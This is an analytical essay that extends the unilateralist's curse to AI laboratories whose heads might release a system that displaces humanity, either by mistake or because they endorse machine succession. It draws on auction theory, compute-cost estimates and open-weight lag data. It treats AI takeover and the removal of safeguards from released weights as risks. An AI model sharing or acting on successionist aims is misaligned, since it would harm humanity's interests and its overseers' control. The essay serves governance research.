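# Does the unilateralist's curse describe AI builders who want machines to succeed humanity?

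## The question and why it matters who builds AGI

The unilateralist's curse is a model of how groups come to take harmful steps that most of their members oppose. It applies when any member can take a step that affects everybody, and each decides alone while wanting what is best for all. Members judge the step differently, so the one who overrates it most takes it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg set out the model and proposed ways to counter the effect in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Advanced AI looks like an obvious case, since several laboratories are building systems whose release could change life for everyone. But some people in AI would be glad to see machines replace humanity, and it is unclear whether a model of well-meant mistakes describes them.

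The heads of two AI laboratories might each have the same newly trained system, which would take control of human affairs away from people if released. The first head studies the test results, wrongly thinks the system is safe for people, and releases it. The second reads the same results correctly and expects the system to displace people. She approves of that and releases it too.

Both releases leave everyone else in the same position, but different things could have stopped them beforehand. A better test, or a colleague who spotted the flaw in the old one, might have stopped the first head. The second head already had the facts right, so there was no factual mistake to correct.

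### Misjudging a shared goal and having another goal

Both laboratories are presumably trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, and unaligned otherwise. The head of the first laboratory mistakenly believes that her system is aligned. If the head of the second intends her system to displace people and it does so, then it is aligned with her by this definition. Progress in alignment research would therefore help the first head avoid a disaster, but it might only help the second displace people.

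The second head is a successionist, meaning she thinks it would be good or right for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. She is invented, but people at real laboratories share her view. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on a "worthy successor" to humanity, held in New York in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from one of the major AI companies said he could accept humans not surviving, because AI systems learned from human text and something of the human spirit would live on in them.

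Attendance alone is weak evidence that someone wants machines to succeed humanity. One speaker, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should stay a tool, and some guests hoped that people would survive in some form by merging with machines. Judging from the article, the researcher also held no leadership position. The article is good evidence that successionists work at major AI companies, but weak evidence about the views of anyone who could order a release.

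Suppose both heads were convinced that the system will displace people. The first would stop, because she wanted what her critics wanted and had misjudged how to get it. The second would still release it, because she already agreed with her critics about what would happen and disagreed about whether it was desirable. Real people will not always fit one case or the other. A successionist might approve of replacement only because she believes the machines will be conscious, and she could be wrong about that. But the two pure cases call for different responses, and a policy designed for one could fail completely in the other.

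### Why the number of capable builders matters

Bostrom and his co-authors use the term "unilateralist situation" for cases where any one of several actors can take, or block, a step that affects all of them, whatever the others think. In one of their examples, about geoengineering, each of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. If nineteen decide against it and one decides in favour, the temperature drops for all twenty.

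In such a situation the number of capable actors matters a great deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that each laboratory able to build a dangerous system has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to release it, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one is willing is about 23 per cent with five laboratories, 64 per cent with twenty, and 92 per cent with fifty. Assuming independence probably overstates the effect, since laboratories that rely on the same faulty test would tend to err together. The risk would then still rise with the number of laboratories, but more slowly.

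The arithmetic is the same whether the 5 per cent stands for the chance of an honest mistake or the chance that a laboratory's head wants people replaced. A growing number of builders is therefore a concern in both cases, and even a rare view can matter once enough people can act on it. The remedies differ, though, because better evidence can make a mistake less likely, but it is much less clear how it would affect someone's wish to see people replaced.

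### How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

The number of builders will depend largely on cost. The easiest part of that cost to track is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers estimate how much less compute a developer needs each year to match a level of ability that someone has already reached.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. They related a model's capability C to its training compute F with the equation C = k log F + b, where k measures how much capability rises with extra compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b measures the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within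 each generation share a recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

That factor of 6 is based on little data. Each Llama generation contributed only four models. The two older generations imply factors of about 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 implies about 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to leave it out.

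The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published a much higher estimate the same month. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, its author identified the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier one, and fitted a line through them. An average of the slopes, weighted by the author's judgement, gives a yearly factor of about 60, while the median slope gives 16. The author expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200, which includes most positions in the debate.

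Others put the rate lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that agree fairly well. One is that the compute needed halves every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× a year, and Gundlach and colleagues derived a figure of about 3× a year from the prices of open models.

The gap between these rates grows quickly. The last column below shows each rate applied to a training run that costs $100 million today, assuming the price of compute does not change.

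| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability | Cost of matching the run two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, as cited in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | about 3× | about $11 million |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | about 6× | about $2.8 million |
| MIRI, median slope | 16× | about $390,000 |
| MIRI, weighted average | about 60× | about $28,000 |

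A large company can afford the first of these sums, and a few friends could afford the last. The evidence does not settle which is nearer the truth. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the decline at severalfold a year and possibly tenfold or more. It warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also raises the possibility that most of the gain comes from better training data and less from new algorithms. If so, a latecomer would need the data as well as the published methods, and the saving might spread less widely than the table implies.

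### How far open-weight models trail

Many people who want a capable system don't need to train one. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and controls who can use the model. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long a new capability is controlled only by the few companies that first reach it.

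Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured this lag in May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed one. In index points, the gap was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

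More recent figures are similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a different index on 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyberattack skills, where misuse is an immediate worry. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* tested a newer open model and put the lag at the upper end of that range.

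The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also hold back some of their best systems, so an index of published scores misses them. The gap could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late 2026 that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could reach nine months. It cited tighter American export controls on chips and new obstacles to distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

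Even a lag of a year would be short compared with a release, which is permanent. As AISI points out, once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and others can remove its safeguards. Publishing weights is therefore itself a unilateral step, since one developer can decide to do it, and it increases the number of people able to take the next step.

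### What the cost figures leave open

All these figures show costs falling for abilities that AI systems already have, but they do not show that AGI is cheap or ever will be. The first training run to reach a new level can become more expensive every year even while the cost of matching last year's model falls sharply. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and very large training runs, but they lacked the data to test this. Their estimate also covers only the final training run, leaving out salaries and failed experiments. And downloading a model does not give someone the ability to build its successor.

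If AGI stays expensive, only a handful of companies and perhaps governments will be able to build it, and the views of a few dozen people will matter most. If the cost of matching the first AGI falls as it has for earlier systems, the number of builders could grow greatly within a few years, and the aims of unusual people would matter as well as those of influential ones. Planning for only one of these cases seems unwise.

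The first question about the second laboratory head is whether the curse describes her at all. Bostrom and his co-authors assume that all the actors aim at the common good and disagree only about whether a step serves it. A successionist may well say that she aims at the common good too, provided that machines count towards it. But rather than describe her action as an error, it may be more accurate to say that, where anyone can act, the person who most wants the outcome decides for everybody.

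The other question is whether the proposed remedies could restrain her. Under the principle of conformity, the main proposal, actors concerned for the common good should act alone less often, by just enough to cancel the curse. They might do so by pooling their evidence, trusting their own estimates less when others disagree, or leaving the decision to a vote or a law. The first head has a reason to accept any of these, since each makes her less likely to do something she would regret. It is unclear whether the second head has any reason to accept them, since she expects to regret nothing.

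## The unilateralist's curse among people who share a goal

The first laboratory head releases her system because she misreads the test results. Bostrom and colleagues built their model around mistakes like hers. In their model, a group of well-meaning people can be very likely to take a harmful step even when each member, alone, would rarely take it.

### How the model works

Suppose N actors can each take a step that affects everyone. The step has a single true value, V*, which is positive if the step would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. Each actor has only an estimate of V*, which equals V* plus an independent random error, d. An actor takes the step if her estimate is above zero and otherwise does nothing.

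If V* is negative, everyone should hold back. An actor wrongly acts only if her error d is greater than −V*, because her estimate is then above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. An actor holds back with probability F(−V*) and wrongly acts with probability 1 − F(−V*).

The group avoids the step only if all N actors hold back. Since their errors are independent, the chance of that is F(−V*) raised to the power N. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

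P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

As N grows, P climbs towards 1, except when errors have a limit and the step is so harmful that even the largest possible error would leave the estimate negative. In that case nobody ever takes the step, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier working-paper version of the article.

In their main example, errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures the typical size of an error, so at V* = −1 the step's harm is about the size of a typical error. F(1) is about 0.841, so a single actor wrongly takes this step 15.9 per cent of the time. The table shows how this chance rises with the number of actors, both for this step and for one twice as harmful.

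| Number of actors | Chance that someone acts, V* = −1 | Chance that someone acts, V* = −2 | Average size of the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% | 1.87 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 2.51 |

Bostrom and his co-authors write that for V* = −1 the chance passes 50 per cent with just four actors. Strictly, it takes five, but their argument doesn't depend on the difference.

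The pattern arises because one person is enough to take the step, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate in the group. Each person's error averages zero whatever the group's size, but the largest error grows with the group, from an average of 1.16 among five actors to 2.51 among a hundred (last column). When V* = −1, the highest of five estimates averages about 0.16, just enough to favour the step, and the highest of a hundred averages about 1.5.

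Underestimates do not make up for this, so the group leans strongly towards action even though none of its members does. If the step is good, with V* = +1, the group misses out only when every actor underrates it badly enough to hold back. With five actors, the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

With five actors, the expected loss is greatest when V* is close to −1, because hardly anyone misjudges a much worse step badly enough to take it. But the model measures harm relative to the size of people's errors, so even a disastrous release could be only one or two standard deviations below zero if experts' estimates of what an AI system will do are wildly inaccurate. The curse is more serious when nobody can undo the step. Even when people can undo it, doing so wastes effort, and those who disagree may keep reversing one another's work.

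### The winner's curse in auctions

The model adapts an older idea about auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who wrote in 1971 about bidding for drilling rights. Suppose the oil under a tract is worth the same to every company, and the companies' experts estimate its value correctly on average. The company with the most optimistic experts will tend to bid the most, win the tract, and then find less oil than it expected.

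Economists say such a tract has a common value. The opposite is a private value, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) gives the example of what dinner with a celebrity is worth to each bidder at a charity auction.

According to Bostrom and colleagues, the winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse have the same basic structure, but a bidder wants to profit, while the actors in the unilateralist's curse want to do good for everyone. An overconfident bidder loses her own money without harming her rivals, but a mistaken unilateralist also harms the people who judged the step correctly.

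Experiments suggest that people make this mistake. In one that Thaler describes, Bazerman and Samuelson ran 48 auctions in which business students bid for the value of jars of coins and other objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the average winner lost $2.01.

Those students might have learned to do better if they had received feedback between auctions. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) describes auctions in which bidders saw the results after each round. Each bidder received a private estimate within a known distance, ε, of the true value. The bidder with the highest of n estimates should expect the true value to be lower than that estimate by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 60 per cent of ε with four bidders and 75 per cent with seven. Bidders with some experience made an average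 profit of $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four. In groups of six or seven, they did not allow enough for the extra rivals and lost an average of $0.54, whereas theory predicted that rational bidders would make $4.82.

Real auctions are harder to interpret. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, whose work Kagel and Levin discuss, found that early offshore oil leases lost money on average when seven or more companies bid. The winner's curse would explain those losses, but so would companies failing to expect so many rivals, and Hendricks and his co-authors preferred the second explanation. All of this evidence comes from people bidding for their own profit. It makes it plausible that people acting for the common good would also trust their own estimates too much, but it does not test that directly.

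### Why a majority can be right when a lone actor is wrong

Other work on group decisions is much more optimistic about large groups. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. In modern form, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, he assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that the voters' successes are independent. Under these conditions a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right answer, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows.

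Bostrom and colleagues describe their result as, in a sense, the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. The same people with the same errors can do very well or very badly, depending on whether they decide by majority or each can act alone. If 21 actors judge a step with V* = −1, each of them is right 84.1 per cent of the time. A majority would wrongly favour the step about once in 8,000 cases, but if any one of them can act alone, someone takes it in 97 per cent of cases.

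Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that one option is correct regardless of what the voters think. The unilateralist's curse similarly assumes that an action has a true value, because otherwise the highest estimate of its value could not be too high.

### When one actor can block a good step

In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr has to stay there. When a step needs everybody's cooperation, as it does here, the most pessimistic actor decides. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If five actors each have a veto over a step with V* = +1, there is a 57.8 per cent chance that at least one wrongly blocks it.

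The United Nations Security Council gives each of its five permanent members a veto. Bostrom and his co-authors accept that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests, while others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an argument like that is the real reason. An agreement among AI laboratories to delay a dangerous system could be blocked in the same way if it needed every laboratory's signature.

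### Rabbits, the hydrogen bomb and Joseph Rotblat

Australia had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their numbers grew dramatically, and they destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues treat this as one of the clearer cases of unilateral action turning out badly. Austin seems to have misjudged the harm, as the model requires, but it is less clear that he was trying to serve the common good. The benefits he reportedly mentioned were a touch of home and some hunting.

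Their other main case is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite and fuelled the Cold War. They acknowledged publication could help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb, but argued the benefits were greater.

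Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake. Even if it was, it may not be an example of the curse, because the magazine and the governments could have agreed about the likely effects while valuing open debate and military secrecy differently. The governments also had an interest in keeping a powerful weapon to themselves.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat fits the model better. In 1939 he realised that uranium fission could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and Britain's bomb project followed. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project. Over those years, his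 concern for the public interest seems to have stayed much the same while his view of the facts changed.

These are illustrations that the authors chose, so they say little about how often the curse occurs.

### Where existing safeguards already limit the curse

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often limit the damage in practice. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because the later stages of development exist partly to catch dangerous drugs. Countries considering a project with global effects would probably negotiate first, and would share information and estimates as they did. Market economies even depend on entrepreneurs pursuing ideas that most people think are worthless.

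Armstrong therefore expects the curse to matter most where society has no such protection, and he picks out rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas, and new technologies. His example of poor regulation is leaded petrol, since governments in the 1920s had no efficient way to detect and control pollution. People have little experience of extreme disasters, so they have to rely on theory and their estimates vary widely. In the model, that means a larger standard deviation, which makes a mistaken step more likely. Armstrong thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would combine all three problems.

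His argument also means the model covers fewer cases. The formula treats a step as complete once one actor takes it. If a regulator or a later test can still stop the step, no single actor controls the outcome. The risk to the world from one AI laboratory's bad decision therefore depends on whether anyone could stop a release, as well as on how many laboratories could release a system.

### What each assumption does

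The model assumes that actors' errors are independent, but people who share evidence and methods tend to make similar errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about juries. Suppose V* = −1 and any two actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that someone acts is then about 41 per cent with five actors, compared with 58 per cent if their errors were independent. With twenty actors, it is about 65 per cent, compared with 97 per cent. Shared errors also make majorities less reliable, so the gap between voting and acting alone is smaller than it would be if errors were independent.

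The errors in the model also average zero, so the curse can arise without any general optimism. If the actors are optimists, even a single actor may be likely to go wrong, but Bostrom and colleagues treat that as a separate problem in the working paper. If they are pessimists, the curse may sometimes usefully offset their caution, but the chance of a mistaken step still rises with their number. People who build AI may well be more optimistic about it than average, since pessimists have less reason to enter the field. The curse would then add to the effect of that bias.

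The model also assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it. This is reasonable for publishing a secret, since readers learn the same thing from any source, but less reasonable for AGI, because a careful laboratory might build a safer system than a careless one. The model therefore leaves out the motive of a laboratory head who believes the world would be better off without AGI but builds it to prevent a worse rival from getting there first.

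The actors are also naive, in that each acts on her own estimate without asking why nobody else has acted. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* itself discusses how rational actors could correct for this. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, an essay, accepts the formal result but emphasises how much the curse depends on actors failing to make that correction.

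For a successionist, the assumptions about values and motives matter most. One is that the step has a common value, so any gap between an actor's estimate and V* is an error. The other is that every actor wants to serve the common good, so correcting her error is enough to change what she does.

### How the authors marked the limits of the model

Bostrom and colleagues say that self-interest does not cause the harm in their model. In a note to the working paper, they separately give two reasons why a self-interested actor might do something bad for everyone. She might overestimate what she stands to gain, or her interests might conflict with the common good. An overestimate resembles the mistake in the model because better evidence could correct it, but an actor with conflicting interests could do harm even if she had every fact right.

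Another note treats the actors as players in a game who share a utility function, so they value every outcome identically. It cites *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012), which explicitly assumes that the actors have identical preferences, cannot communicate, and all follow the same strategy. Armstrong proves that if this strategy is the best one they could share, no actor can improve the expected result by departing from it alone. The proof works because an improvement for one actor is an improvement for all of them. An actor who wanted a different outcome might have a good reason to depart from the strategy.

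"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Principle of Conformity" also discusses how motives can be hard to classify. It mentions a possible objection that Galileo's conflict with the Church was not a true unilateralist situation, partly because the people involved may not have cared purely about the common good. It also describes an imaginary cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. The bosses might believe that they care about the common good, even if others assume they don't, and so might follow the principle of conformity and help to keep the cartel together.

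The second laboratory head is in a unilateralist situation, and like the mafia bosses she may believe she is serving the common good. But the formula gives only the chance that someone misjudges V*. If she values the outcome differently from everyone else, the model has no term for that difference.

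## What changes when the actors want different things

The missing term is easy to add. Let V be the value of the step by a stated reference, which here is human welfare. An actor's valuation of the step is then

valuation = V + b + e

Here e is her estimation error, as in the original formula, and b is her value offset, the lasting difference between the step's value by her own goals and its value by the reference. She takes the step if the total is above zero. If b is zero for everyone, this is the original model.

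The first laboratory head has no offset but a large error, while the second has almost no error but a large offset. Both totals are positive, so both release the system.

The chance that someone acts is the same whether the actors' errors or their offsets vary, as long as they vary in the same way. In the original model, there was a 57.8 per cent chance that at least one of five actors would take a step with V = −1. If the actors make no errors but their offsets vary with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the chance is still 57.8 per cent. Anyone who acts then does so because they like the result, not because they have misjudged it. A record of groups taking steps that most of their members opposed would therefore not show whether mistakes or different goals were responsible.

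*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a paper on business strategy, describes a similar effect among managers with different attitudes to risk. It compares a firm that needs every manager's approval for a project with one in which any single manager can approve it (polyarchy). The same managers take more risks under polyarchy, even if none of them is wrong about the odds. The paper suggests that this could help explain why some management teams pursue acquisitions more aggressively than others.

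### What better evidence changes

Suppose each actor averages n independent measurements of the step's effects, each with a typical error of s. The typical error of the average is s/√n, so four times as much evidence halves it. More evidence does not change an actor's offset, b. Each actor's valuation therefore approaches V + b as evidence accumulates, and the valuations of two actors who know all the facts still differ by the gap between their offsets.

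An example with invented numbers shows how much a difference in goals can matter. A hundred actors can each take a step with V = −3, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. If they all share the goal of human welfare, each wrongly acts about once in 740 cases, and the chance that someone acts is 12.6 per cent. If each actor instead has a 1 per cent chance of being a successionist with b = +5, the chance that someone acts rises to 67.3 per cent. This is because the step is worth −3 + 5 = +2 by a successionist's goals, so she takes it 97.7 per cent of the time.

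The table repeats the calculation with worse and better evidence.

| Standard deviation of errors | Someone acts, if all share the goal | Someone acts, if each has a 1% chance of being a successionist | Expected share of successionists among willing actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.96% | 11% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 67.3% | 88% |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 10 million | 63.4% | nearly 100% |
| 0 (no errors) | 0 | 63.4% | 100% |

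Halving the errors from 1 to 0.5 almost removes the danger when everyone shares the goal. When some actors may be successionists, it lowers the chance that someone acts only from 67.3 to 63.4 per cent. Even perfect evidence would not lower it further, because there is a 63.4 per cent chance that at least one of the hundred actors is a successionist. Better evidence also makes each successionist slightly more likely to act, since she is less likely to hold back by mistake.

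The last column shows that most of the willing actors have misjudged the step when the evidence is poor, while almost all of them are successionists when it is good. If researchers became much better at testing AI systems, the total risk would fall, but a larger share of the remaining risk would come from people who would go ahead whatever the tests showed.

Nobody has measured the real numbers, and the result depends heavily on some of them. If the chance of being a successionist were one in a thousand, someone would act 20.8 per cent of the time, or 9.5 per cent if the actors' errors were halved. With five actors and the original 1 per cent chance of being a successionist, someone would act 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent if all the actors shared the goal. The calculation also treats the actors' values as independent. If successionists tend to work together, the same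 number of them would control fewer laboratories, so the chance that any laboratory acts would be lower.

Evidence can restrain people with unusual values as long as the step is bad by those values too. It stops working when the offset is larger than the harm, and this threshold is the main reason the size of the offset matters. Suppose the 1 per cent have an offset of only +2. They like the step more than other people do, but by their own goals it is still worth −1. Someone then acts 25.4 per cent of the time, and halving the errors cuts this to 2.2 per cent.

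### Whether an offset can change

Evidence about a step's effects doesn't change b, but refining one's values might. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models people who pause to refine what they value, and argues that this is different from learning more facts. Under fairly general conditions, pausing has positive expected utility. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, it also tends to create outcomes where both can gain. A successionist who thought harder about her values might therefore move towards her critics, although they might also move towards her.

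Slate Star Codex's *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018) doubts that differences in values go as deep as people suppose. It describes the opposing view, that a dispute about whether foreign aid works should end once the answer is known, but a dispute about whether to help other countries at all would continue.

The formula requires only that offsets last longer than the decision and do not change in response to the kind of evidence that laboratories and regulators normally collect. Someone who believes in moral facts might think an offset is a moral mistake, but even if it were, a better safety test would not correct it.

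The offset b is harder to separate from the error e when a successionist approves of replacement only because she expects the machines to be conscious. Part of what looks like her offset is a factual belief, and any error in that belief belongs in e. Evidence about consciousness could therefore change her valuation, even if evidence about human welfare could not.

### Why the winner's curse needs a common value

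In auction theory, these two sources of disagreement correspond to private and common values. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, review an older model of each. They think the private-value model best fits consumer goods that buyers use up, and the common-value model fits mineral rights.

Bidders for a painting differ in taste, which the common-value model leaves out. They may also be unsure whether it is authentic or what it would resell for, which the private-value model leaves out. Milgrom and Weber therefore built a general model in which an object's value to each bidder can depend on her own information, the other bidders' information and further facts about the object. The two older models are special cases of it.

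The winner's curse arises only when the item for sale has some common value to the bidders. The winner of an oil tract learns that rivals estimating the same oil valued it less, which suggests that she overestimated it. The textbook chapter *Auctions* (Rasmusen 2006) contrasts this with someone buying antique chairs that she will never resell. If she wins, she learns only that other people wanted the chairs less, which tells her nothing about what they are worth to her, although knowing what the others would pay might change how she bids.

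EconPort's *Winner's Curse*, a teaching page, points out that someone usually buys a house after other potential buyers have decided against it or offered less. Whether that should worry her depends on their reasons. If they noticed damp in the walls, she has probably overpaid. If they disliked the long drive to the city and she works from home, their refusal gives her no reason to reconsider.

In a private-value auction with rising bids, the object goes to the bidder who values it most. Milgrom and Weber treat this as a good outcome, because no other allocation could make one person better off without making another worse off. A unilateralist situation also favours whoever values the step most, but everyone else has to live with the step, while losing bidders in an auction only miss out on the object.

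Rasmusen notes that most real auctions combine private and common values. *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values* (Goeree and Offerman, 1999) analyses a mixed auction that closely resembles the formula with an offset. The object has the same value, V, for every bidder, but each bidder also has a private cost, c, so the object is worth V − c to her. Firms bidding for a licence to operate in a market, for example, face the same uncertain demand but have different costs. Each firm knows its own cost but can only estimate V. The private cost corresponds to b in the formula, with the sign reversed.

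In their model, a firm with average costs and an overoptimistic forecast can outbid a more efficient rival with a realistic one. The more uncertain V is, the more often this happens, until the auction does no better than choosing a winner at random. If V is certain, only private costs matter and the most efficient firm wins. Likewise, as evidence improves in the hundred-actor example, the willing actors are increasingly those with the largest offsets rather than the largest errors.

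Goeree and Offerman also find that firms bid more aggressively when the auctioneer releases information about V, because they have less need to guard against the winner's curse. Similarly, a successionist who is unsure what her AI system will do has a reason to wait, and a reliable test could remove that reason.

### Buyers who have no regrets and still do harm

The auctions so far affect only the people who win or lose them. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) considers sales that also harm people who did not buy. Its example is Ukraine, which inherited a huge nuclear arsenal, including 176 intercontinental missiles, when the Soviet Union broke up. Several countries wanted nuclear weapons or the material to make them. Russia and the United States had no use for Ukraine's weapons but greatly feared that someone else would get them.

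In the model, a buyer i who pays a price p gains πᵢ − p, where πᵢ is what the weapons are worth to that buyer. Every other country j suffers a loss αᵢⱼ, which can depend on both who buys the weapons and who suffers the loss. A country cannot avoid the loss by staying out of the auction. As Jehiel and his co-authors put it, buyers cannot "escape to the moon".

If the total harm to others exceeds what the weapons are worth to any buyer, the seller earns most by selling to nobody and collecting payments from the countries that fear a sale. Jehiel and his co-authors see some of this in Ukraine's agreement to give up its weapons. In 1994 Ukraine received $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million from President Clinton. Russia reportedly cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt.

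That result assumes that everyone knows how much harm each buyer would do. In a second version of the model, only the buyer knows this. The harm she would do to others does not affect what she is willing to pay, so the seller cannot learn it from her bid. Some sales then go ahead even though the total loss is greater than the buyer's gain.

In their worked example, the weapons have two possible buyers. The value of the weapons to each buyer, and the harm each would do to the other, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller earns most by selling to whichever buyer values the weapons more, as long as that value is above 0.75. A buyer who values them at 0.8 and would cause harm of 0.9 can therefore get them, for a net loss of 0.1. About 12 per cent of sales in this example do more harm than good. The seller more often makes the opposite mistake and refuses a sale that would have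 done more good than harm.

The buyer who values the weapons at 0.8 does not suffer from the winner's curse, because she knew what they were worth to her and got what she paid for. The other country bears the loss, and teaching her to bid more carefully would not prevent it.

The second laboratory head resembles this buyer but differs in two ways. First, Ukraine could refuse to sell, and other countries could pay it to refuse, whereas a laboratory that already has a dangerous system needs no seller. Second, Jehiel's buyers ignore the harm they do to others, while a successionist may take human losses fully into account and conclude that the gains to the machines are greater. Both kinds of actor have a large offset when human welfare is the reference, but the successionist would deny that she is acting for herself.

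### By whose standard the step happens too often

Because every actor in their model accepts the same standard, Bostrom and his co-authors can say that the actors take bad steps too often. If V* is negative, even the person who took the step would agree, once she knew the facts, that she should have held back. When the actors' goals differ, no such agreement exists, and human welfare is only one possible reference. If the successionist's goals were the reference in the hundred-actor example, V would be +2, the other actors would each have an offset of −5, and the problem would be that the step might never happen.

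One response is to look for a standard that favours no single actor's goals. The step could count as good if most people prefer it, if total gains exceed total losses, or if everybody benefits. The invented steps below each affect five people, whose gains and losses are known exactly.

| Step | Gains and losses | Does a majority prefer it? | Do the gains exceed the losses? | Does everybody benefit? |
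|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, +1, −4, −4 | Yes | No (−5) | No |
| B | +10, −1, −1, −1, −1 | No | Yes (+6) | No |
| C | +3, +3, +3, +3, −1 | Yes | Yes (+11) | No |

If any one of the five can act alone, and each follows her own interests, all three steps happen, because each step benefits at least one person. Majority preference would rule out only B, summing gains and losses would rule out only A, and requiring that everybody benefit would rule out all three. The group therefore acts too often by all three standards, but which steps were bad depends on the standard.

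Each standard also has its own weakness. A majority can impose large losses on a few people for small gains, as in A. Adding up welfare requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and it lets one person with very strong preferences outweigh everyone else, as in B. Requiring everybody to benefit lets a single person block a step as good as C.

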